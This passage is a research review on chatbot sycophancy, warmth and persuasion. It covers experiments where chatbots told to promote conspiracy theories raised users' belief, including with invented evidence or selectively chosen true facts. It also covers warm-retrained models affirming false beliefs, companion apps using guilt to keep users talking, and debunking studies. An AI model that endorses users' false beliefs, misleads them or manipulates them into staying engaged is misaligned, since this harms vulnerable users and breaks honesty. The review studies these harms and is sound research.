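Telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes stopped promoting the theories it was assigned. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun listing accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective at raising belief as ordinary GPT-4o.

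The instruction did not remove the effect entirely, because a chatbot can mislead people with carefully selected true facts. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. This is good evidence from real people for Chandra and colleagues' result about truthful sycophants, and it means a company would miss the problem if it only checked whether each sentence was true.

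GPT-5.2 was told to argue for people's theories and allowed to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, so people believed their theory 14.0 points less afterwards. Developers can evidently make a capable model that resists requests to mislead, although the other three newer models did not resist them.

In the first study, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and considered its arguments stronger. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among those whose chatbot had promoted the theory. As in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, users' ratings would be a poor way for a company to identify which chatbot was harming users.

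Costello and colleagues then told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and had a new copy of GPT-4o go through the conversation and rebut the false claims. After this correction, belief in the first study fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

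Beliefs acquired in ten minutes are therefore easy to correct, at least straight away. But this correction had an unusual advantage, because participants had been told that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Real users get no such warning, and might have spent weeks telling friends about the theory before anyone disagreed.

A change in belief also did not lead to an equal change in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by about 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and by less with Gemini. Conviction is only one part of entrenchment, and these results give little reason to think that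 a brief conversation that strengthens someone's belief would also make them act on it.

Chatbots in these studies were following instructions to persuade, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would normally change its position if the user did. But everyone in the study already half-believed the theory, so the chatbot was partly endorsing an existing suspicion. Together with Rathje and colleagues' results, this is strong evidence for R2 when a chatbot gives reasons for its endorsement and the person is still undecided. The evidence that ordinary, uninstructed sycophancy raises conviction is much weaker.

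### From volunteers to delusions

All of these experiments used volunteers from the general public, who had only short conversations with the chatbots. None recruited people because they had psychosis. Costello and colleagues also excluded anyone who was already convinced, and they leave the entrenchment of firm believers to future research. Someone who is already 95% sure of a belief can become only five percentage points more certain, so harm would be more likely to appear as an increasingly elaborate belief or a refusal to listen to others.

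Conversation length is probably the largest difference. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT, while most people in Costello and colleagues' studies spent less than ten minutes. If each reply provided new evidence, as in Chandra and colleagues' model, a long conversation could have a far greater effect than any measured in the experiments. But the effect might also level off once the chatbot had run out of arguments, or once the user had learned to expect its agreement. The chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed cannot show which happens, because they contain no ratings of conviction.

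The definition of a delusion also limits what the experiments can tell us. If a patient's certainty no longer responds to evidence, a chatbot's agreement may have no more effect on it than a doctor's disagreement. R2 would then matter most earlier, while the person still has doubts and is asking about them. Brooks was at this stage when he kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks. The Bayesian user is in a similar position, because an impartial source could change her mind even at 99% certainty. The model's "delusional spiral" therefore shows how someone can become confident in a mistake, but it leaves out whatever makes a delusion resistant to correction.

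The content of the belief might also matter. A chatbot can correct a claim about aircraft trails by explaining how they form, but it has no independent information about whether a user's neighbours are poisoning his water. It also has no real evidence for the poisoning, so it must invent some or rely on what the user has told it. If one-sided facts are what raise certainty, this might make its endorsement less persuasive than in the experiments. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests, however, that feeling understood and validated could itself draw a user further into a false belief, whatever its content. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment is evidence against this for political opinions, but their participants had only a short discussion with a chatbot, which gave them little time to become attached to it.

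## What emotional support adds to agreement

R3 is the premise that emotional support makes endorsement more frequent or more persuasive. These two effects require different evidence. Researchers can test whether warmth makes a chatbot agree more by retraining a model to be warmer and counting its errors. Testing whether warmth makes agreement more convincing requires measuring what people believe, but most studies of attachment to chatbots have measured loneliness or dependence instead.

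### Retraining models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran the main experiment on the first question. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then retrained five models on the rewritten replies: Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. Human raters agreed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

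The researchers tested each model on four sets of questions, before and after retraining. The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The disinformation set tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models seldom failed it, so the relative increase was among the largest. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, and a warm model might begin, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

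The average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since none of the four averages reaches 10.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question. Some of these expressed a feeling or an attitude to the chatbot, and others stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, but the warm models got worse by more:

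| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The gap widened when the user expressed sadness without stating a belief, but when the user stated a false belief, also expressing an emotion made little further difference. Saying that the user felt close to the chatbot had no significant effect. This suggests that the model's training matters more than whether the user sounds attached, although a single sentence of affection does not closely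 simulate a long relationship.

A company can make a chatbot warm by retraining it or, more cheaply, by writing instructions for an existing model. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions as a prompt, accuracy did not always fall, and it fell less than with retraining. When users stated false beliefs, however, it still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

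The experiment tested single answers to questions with known answers, and all five models are now old. The users were not real people, and none of them was deluded. Still, if warmth caused the errors, the result supports the part of R3 about how often chatbots endorse false beliefs.

### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Retraining a model on a small collection of text can damage unrelated abilities, so a warm model might make more mistakes because of the retraining itself rather than the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates to before. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

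In their strongest check, they retrained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. This suggests that retraining alone did not cause the warm models' errors.

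The cold comparison has a weakness, because concise, direct replies may suit factual questions, which could have masked damage from the retraining. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one, so the training changed it more gently. A better control would be a model retrained on the original replies, with no change of tone.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that control. They rebuilt the collection of conversations on a larger scale, with 15,870 of them, and retrained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, after neutral and then warm retraining:

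| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| General knowledge | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Medical knowledge | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

Neutral retraining did about as much harm as warm retraining. On the three knowledge tests, their averages were within about a point of each other. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the conversations and the tests caused most of the damage, and that warmth was not the root cause.

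Shi and colleagues' results seriously challenge the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but they don't refute the finding about false beliefs. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues graded free text, where a warm model has more room to soften a correction. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test was also a forced choice, and the models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before retraining, so the rate could not rise much further. Their three models also had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and small models lose abilities more easily.

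In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They made one set of replies warm throughout and varied the tone of the other by subject, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for questions that invite sycophancy and warm ones for emotional support. This time, warm retraining did little harm to factual knowledge. But all three models' scores fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on the honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives as true when asked neutrally. With the varied tone, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. Both sets used the same user prompts, so a mismatch with the tests probably doesn't explain the difference. It suggests that applying warmth to everything does some harm, despite the paper's title.

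The two groups also disagree about emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the test questions. Honesty improved by 5 to 24 points in all six models they tested this way, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them, partly because one model sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer.

### Whether a chatbot can be warm and still disagree

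If warmth and agreement always came together, developers would have to choose between a kind chatbot and an honest one. Some evidence suggests that current models link the two. Researchers can "steer" a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity while it writes. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it much less warm. This happened even when the researchers simultaneously steered it towards warmth, using a warmth pattern with the part that overlapped with sycophancy removed. Users' complaints that GPT-5 was colder than the more sycophantic GPT-4o are consistent with this result.

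The best evidence on recent models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which scored sycophancy and acknowledgement separately. The paper gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by friends for saying so. A chatbot fails on sycophancy if it agrees that the earth is flat, and on acknowledgement if it lectures the user on physics and ignores the humiliation. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which one language model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages, and another graded the chatbot's replies.

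With ordinary instructions, the eight models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. They failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the relevant scenarios, though only about a third of those failures were severe. Seven of the eight failed on acknowledgement in 5.5% or less. Instructions to put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic, but models also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users felt. For four of the models, the researchers also wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and acknowledgement. The results for two of them show the pattern:

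| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, both aims | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The prompt with both aims reduced sycophancy by about half or more in all four models without making them colder. It reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy prompt did, so some conflict between the aims remains. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the prompt by hand to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

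Even without special instructions, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged feelings at least as reliably as Gemini and yielded less than half as often. A model can therefore acknowledge a feeling without endorsing a false belief. However, acknowledgement is narrower than the warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues trained into their models. A companion app that promises affection has to offer more than a sentence recognising that the user was humiliated, and none of these scenarios lasted for weeks.

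Training a model for empathy alone still looks risky. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one small model mainly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, slightly more sycophantic, and worse at recalling facts and staying honest. They ran this experiment only once, but a company would be doing something similar if it trained a companion on how much comfort users reported.

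### Whether people give a warm chatbot more credence

Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing whether warmth makes the same endorsement more convincing, in an experiment with 804 people. Participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person who had described it online and been judged in the wrong by other users. They then read a chatbot's reply that either took that person's side or did not. The researchers also varied the style, so half of the replies sounded like a machine and half like a close friend.

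In one experiment, participants imagined a quarrel and read a single reply about it. Replies that took their side raised their ratings of how right they were by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and a friendly style made no difference. This is direct evidence against the idea that warmth makes agreement more persuasive, at least in this setting. Participants couldn't form an attachment from one message, so the experiment leaves open whether months of affection would have an effect. It also measured belief about who was right in a dispute, not belief in a conspiracy or a delusion.

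In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed real conflicts, and the sycophantic chatbot raised their ratings of how right they were by about 1 point. People also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. The experiment did not vary the chatbot's tone, but the result suggests that trust can come from agreement as well as make it more persuasive. Someone who likes being told he is right may return to the chatbot to hear it again and become attached. The final paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

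In the experiment with imaginary disputes, friendliness did change how moral and well-meaning people considered the chatbot. The coefficients suggest that it improved their impressions mainly when the chatbot had disagreed with them. Sycophantic replies may have seemed well-meaning already. If so, warmth could be more useful to a chatbot that corrects people than to one that flatters them. Research on rapport in debunking has tested this directly.

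### What weeks of companionship do

A study of attachment has to last longer than one conversation. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They steered Llama-70b to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, disclosed personal details, simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics.

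People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale and about 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. Their reliance on the chatbot, which included acting on its advice, was only about 3 points higher. The topic mattered more, with reliance almost 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, and the most effusive version put some people off. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect.

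Participants stayed attached to relationship-seeking chatbots even as they came to like them less. These chatbots were much more engaging than the others on the first day, but by the twentieth session that advantage had shrunk by 62%. About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about leaving it, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

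The trial did find that, after a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious and has feelings, by 4.9 points out of 100. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the equivalent difference a month later was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Claims of sentience were common in the donated chat logs from people who had been harmed, so real delusions can draw on the belief that AI is conscious.

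But the result doesn't show that attachment made the chatbot more credible. The relationship-seeking versions talked as though they had feelings and experiences, so they gave people apparent evidence of consciousness every weekday for a month. To separate the effect of attachment from the effect of that evidence, researchers would need a chatbot that was equally affectionate but plainly denied being conscious. Most participants still thought at the end of the study that AI was not truly conscious, and believing that it might be is not a delusion.

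OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an earlier four-week trial and described it in two papers, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Belief was not among them, so the trial cannot show whether dependent users became more likely to accept what the chatbot told them.

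The wider research has the same gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles, of which 36 dealt mainly with dependence and only 7 with psychosis. People who were dependent on chatbots tended to have more mental health symptoms, but this correlation cannot show which came first.

Mohit Chandra and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the Bayesian model, surveyed 283 people with mental health problems about harm from chatbots they had used. Some reported that a chatbot had reinforced false beliefs. This is at least evidence about belief, but it leaves out anyone who still held a false belief and so didn't recognise it as false. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of support from that of agreement.

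### When the chatbot replaces other people

Attachment to a chatbot could entrench a belief by leaving the user with fewer conversations with people who might disagree, even if it never made the chatbot more persuasive. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who seems to fit this account. She had no psychiatric history, but she was caring for a toddler who was often ill, preparing to return to a demanding job and unhappy in her marriage. About a year before she needed treatment, she began using a chatbot for emotional support, and over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night.

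The chatbot seemed attentive in a way her husband was not, and she spoke to him less. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she began to suspect he was secretly writing them. The suspicion became a fixed belief, and she later thought the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, less chatbot use, psychotherapy and an explanation of how the technology works.

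Treuer and Incze do not report that the chatbot ever endorsed her belief that her husband was behind the messages. Instead, she took its kindness as evidence for that belief, in a way that R3 does not cover. A less sycophantic but equally comforting chatbot would not necessarily have prevented this. She also lost the chance to test her suspicion by talking to her husband, though he might have found it hard to convince her otherwise.

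The case does not show that the chatbot displaced the woman's husband. Her marriage was already troubled, she was sleeping badly, and withdrawing from other people is often an early sign of psychosis. Treuer and Incze accept that her heavy use might have been a result of her illness rather than a cause. The four-week British trial is better evidence on displacement. In that trial, relationship-seeking chatbots did not change participants' scores on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. But participants used them for only 10 minutes a day, and several hours a night may leave little time for friends.

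Some companion apps also try to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with tactics such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people talking longer, often because they were curious or annoyed. The researchers measured engagement and reactions to the app, not whether people came to believe anything false. Longer conversations give a sycophantic chatbot more opportunities to agree, and late ones can cut into sleep, but the link between these tactics and delusions is still conjecture.

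### Whether support could make people less suspicious

Emotional support might also protect people from false beliefs. If Freeman and Garety are right, a companion that eases anxiety and isolation could weaken a persecutory delusion without discussing it. A person who has slept well and feels less alone may more readily accept that the neighbours are just noisy. For this to work, companions would have to relieve loneliness or distress for more than an hour or two, and the relief would have to reduce suspicion.

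Treuer and Incze worry about dependence, but they cite studies in which social chatbots eased loneliness and social anxiety, partly because users found them responsive and attentive. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found the best evidence for chatbots designed as therapy, which can reduce symptoms in the short term. They say the evidence that general companion chatbots provide lasting relief from loneliness is still emerging. Results for a structured therapy program may not apply to an app that offers romance.

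Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation than relationship-avoiding ones, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. They found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. These results count against a general benefit, but the participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom were probably not lonely. The people most likely to benefit from a companion may be those who have nobody else to talk to, and a population-wide average could hide an effect on them.

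No published trial appears to have tested the second step, that relieving loneliness with a chatbot reduces paranoia or belief in conspiracy theories. The software developer's experience suggests that it need not, because she felt better and more understood in the early months, and her suspicion grew out of that feeling. But one patient cannot show what usually happens. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning lonely people who are somewhat suspicious but not psychotic to a warm or a neutral chatbot, neither of which ever endorses their suspicions. If the warm chatbot reduced both loneliness and paranoia over several months, removing emotional support from companion chatbots would take away a protection as well as a risk.

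## Whether rapport helps to correct false beliefs

A companion might weaken a false belief indirectly, by easing the loneliness or anxiety behind it. The correction argument is more ambitious. Its premises are that a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs (D1), that rapport helps it do so (D2), and that companions in real use would use their rapport to correct false beliefs (D3). Nearly all the direct evidence concerns conspiracy theories. It supports D1 well, but it indicates that facts contribute much more than friendliness to changing people's minds.

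### The 2024 experiments

Psychologists long treated conspiracy beliefs as a standard example of beliefs that resist evidence. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand challenged this view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, using experiments on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They suspected earlier corrections had failed because the corrections were too general. For example, a believer may know dozens of details about the collapse of the World Trade Center, and a leaflet cannot answer all of them.

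Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of at least 50. They randomly assigned some to discuss the theory with the chatbot and others to discuss an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the first group, the chatbot received each person's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them to give up the belief. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

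Belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% among people who discussed something else. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, but Costello told DW that most people "just became a little bit more skeptical."

The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months. Average belief had not risen back towards its starting level either time. The conversations also lowered belief in 15 other conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed, by about 3 points.

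A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not significantly lower their belief, but there were too few of them to be sure it had no effect. The chatbot's accuracy depended on the model and its instructions, since chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief about as much as chatbots that argue against one lower it.

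*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the result to theories about events still in the news. The chatbot lowered belief in these theories even though it had little published evidence to draw on. But people it had talked out of theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting, so correcting one belief may leave the tendency to suspect conspiracies mostly intact.

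D1 is well supported for people willing to take a paid survey and read the chatbot's replies. But the 2024 experiments could not test D2, because the chatbot was polite, knowledgeable and apparently neutral all at once. Any of these qualities might have made it persuasive.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,193 people, designed to separate these qualities. The first used GPT-4 and compared the original procedure with seven variants, each changing one feature. If a variant lowered belief by much less than the original, the feature it changed must have mattered.

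| Version in the first experiment | What was different | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the chatbot argued with facts, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Instructions to inform the person, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
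| General statement | The statement that people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the baseline. In that version, the chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Instead of giving evidence, it used analogies and stories, acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11.

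The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether reducing belief required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's own reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated subject, so rating a belief twice does not explain the larger drops. After subtracting that 1.4-point drop from both, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

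Rapport has no time to develop in a single message, so any contribution it made came from the later exchanges. Those exchanges accounted for roughly a fifth of the effect, with a plausible range from nothing to about two-fifths. Even that share may not come from rapport, because a longer conversation also lets the chatbot answer objections.

### What the chatbot's messages contained

Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the chatbot's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. They then estimated each family's association with belief change, holding the others constant. A message one standard deviation higher in factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and one that cited more sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. For rapport, which covered validating the person, finding common ground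 and attending to feelings, the figure was −0.1 (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 1.9). Stories and appeals to empathy did no better than rapport.

These associations could be misleading, because the chatbot might have offered more validation to people who seemed upset or stubborn, which would make validation look less useful than it was. The randomised versions provide a better test, because two of them happened to change rapport a lot. When the researchers told the chatbot only to inform, its first messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport but about the same on factual rebuttal. The concise version also dropped most of the pleasantries. Neither version was detectably less effective than the baseline. The version without facts had as much rapport as the baseline but was about a third as effective.

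Participants' own explanations agree with the experimental comparisons. Those whose belief had weakened mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims, and few mentioned the chatbot's trustworthiness. However, people do not always know why they changed their minds, and some may prefer to credit the evidence rather than admit that the chatbot's kindness influenced them.

### How far these results count against rapport

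The experiments show that a chatbot can debunk a conspiracy theory without rapport, but rapport may still help. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect. The version that only informed people could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.7 points less effective than the baseline to 4.9 points more effective. Rapport could therefore contribute as much as a third of the effect without being detected.

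The debate version is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the researchers told participants to expect a debate but did not make the chatbot any colder. The chatbot could still be courteous, which may have removed any hostility the introduction created.

The conversations also had little rapport to remove. Justin Dollman, who tried a public version of the 2024 chatbot, found its tone generic, like customer service, and suspected that some believers would find it patronising (Dollman, 2025, in *Debunkbot Analysis*). Cutting such phrases is not much like taking away a trusted companion. The raters scored the chatbot's attempts to build rapport rather than whether participants felt understood.

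No participant in these studies had a prior bond with the chatbot. Someone who has confided in the same companion for months might give more weight to its disagreement, or might feel betrayed by it. Researchers could test this by having people talk to either a warm or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, then having each chatbot present the same evidence against a false belief. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

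Research on trust in AI gives some support to D2. *Just the Facts* reports three experiments with 2,594 people, in which those who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Each extra point on a 7-point trust scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. The chatbot still lowered belief by almost 11 points among people with low trust. Trusting AI in general is different from liking a particular chatbot, but if attachment increases trust, it might make a correction somewhat more effective.

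### Whether people care who is correcting them

Rapport depends partly on who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though everyone talked to GPT-4o. In half of the conversations, the researchers also instructed it to sound more like a human. About half the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

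Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the human-like tone made a significant difference. Of the participants who expected an expert, 45% later described the other party in terms that implied a human, while 21% correctly suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Almost half of each group left before the end, and slightly more left when they expected an expert. The result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

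*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite in an experiment with 554 British and American adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory, and the researchers introduced it either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist in training. They added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human version plausible. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human.

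Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. The researchers suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and are especially wary of them on health matters. The study excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the human-label group with more trusting participants.

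If the second result is right, the messenger matters, but it helped by seeming impartial rather than affectionate. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* fits this explanation. When researchers led people to see a chatbot as politically biased, those people found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A companion might start with an advantage because people tend to see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased, but it could lose that advantage the first time it disagreed.

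Experiments that vary warmth have produced mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people read a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. The neutral assistant that did not tailor its arguments to the user was the most persuasive. Warmth did not increase persuasion by increasing trust. The participants had no opinion to defend, so the experiment is closer to advice than to debunking.

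*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers to factual questions when the chatbot was warm. This is some evidence that warmth makes people more willing to accept what a chatbot tells them, which is the part of R3 on which Cheng and colleagues found no effect.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

Some people try to change minds without presenting facts. In "street epistemology", the questioner asks people why they hold a belief and how reliable their reasons are, but doesn't tell them they are wrong. The approach depends on respectful conversation, so it might suit a companion chatbot better than debate would.

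Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that used two techniques from street epistemology. It first asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then discussed any reservations they had. Other participants wrote down either their reasons or their reservations, without a conversation. The survey included 2,036 Americans, and the researchers chose theories that participants mostly agreed with but usually still had some doubt about.

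Average belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This gives little reason to think that talking to the chatbot worked better than filling in a text box. No group skipped both tasks, so some of the fall could have come from people giving a less extreme answer the second time they were asked. However, belief changed little in the control groups of the other experiments, which suggests that this effect is usually minor.

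People with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies did not change their beliefs significantly after any of the tasks. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, a chatbot that presented facts lowered belief by about 9 points even among the tenth of participants who endorsed the most conspiracy theories. The studies measured these tendencies differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that committed believers need something new to consider, which questions alone do not provide.

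Meyer and colleagues point out that someone could also use this questioning technique to weaken a true belief. When another group wrote down their reservations about ordinary claims, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, their belief fell by about as much.

### Bringing people into the conversation

Evidence can change people's minds only if they read it, so rapport might help by bringing people into a conversation they would otherwise avoid and keeping them there. The debunking experiments could not test this, because participants were paid to take part and most did not know in advance that the subject would be conspiracy theories.

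The people who choose to talk to a debunking chatbot are not typical believers. After the 2024 paper, the researchers opened a public version of their chatbot at debunkbot.com, which received more than 30,000 visitors in about four months. Most left without finishing a conversation. Dollman analysed those who finished and found that 68% of those who stated a party leaned Democratic, while 11.5% leaned Republican. More of the people who finished had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of those who finished asked the researchers not to use their data, and this group may have included the most suspicious people.

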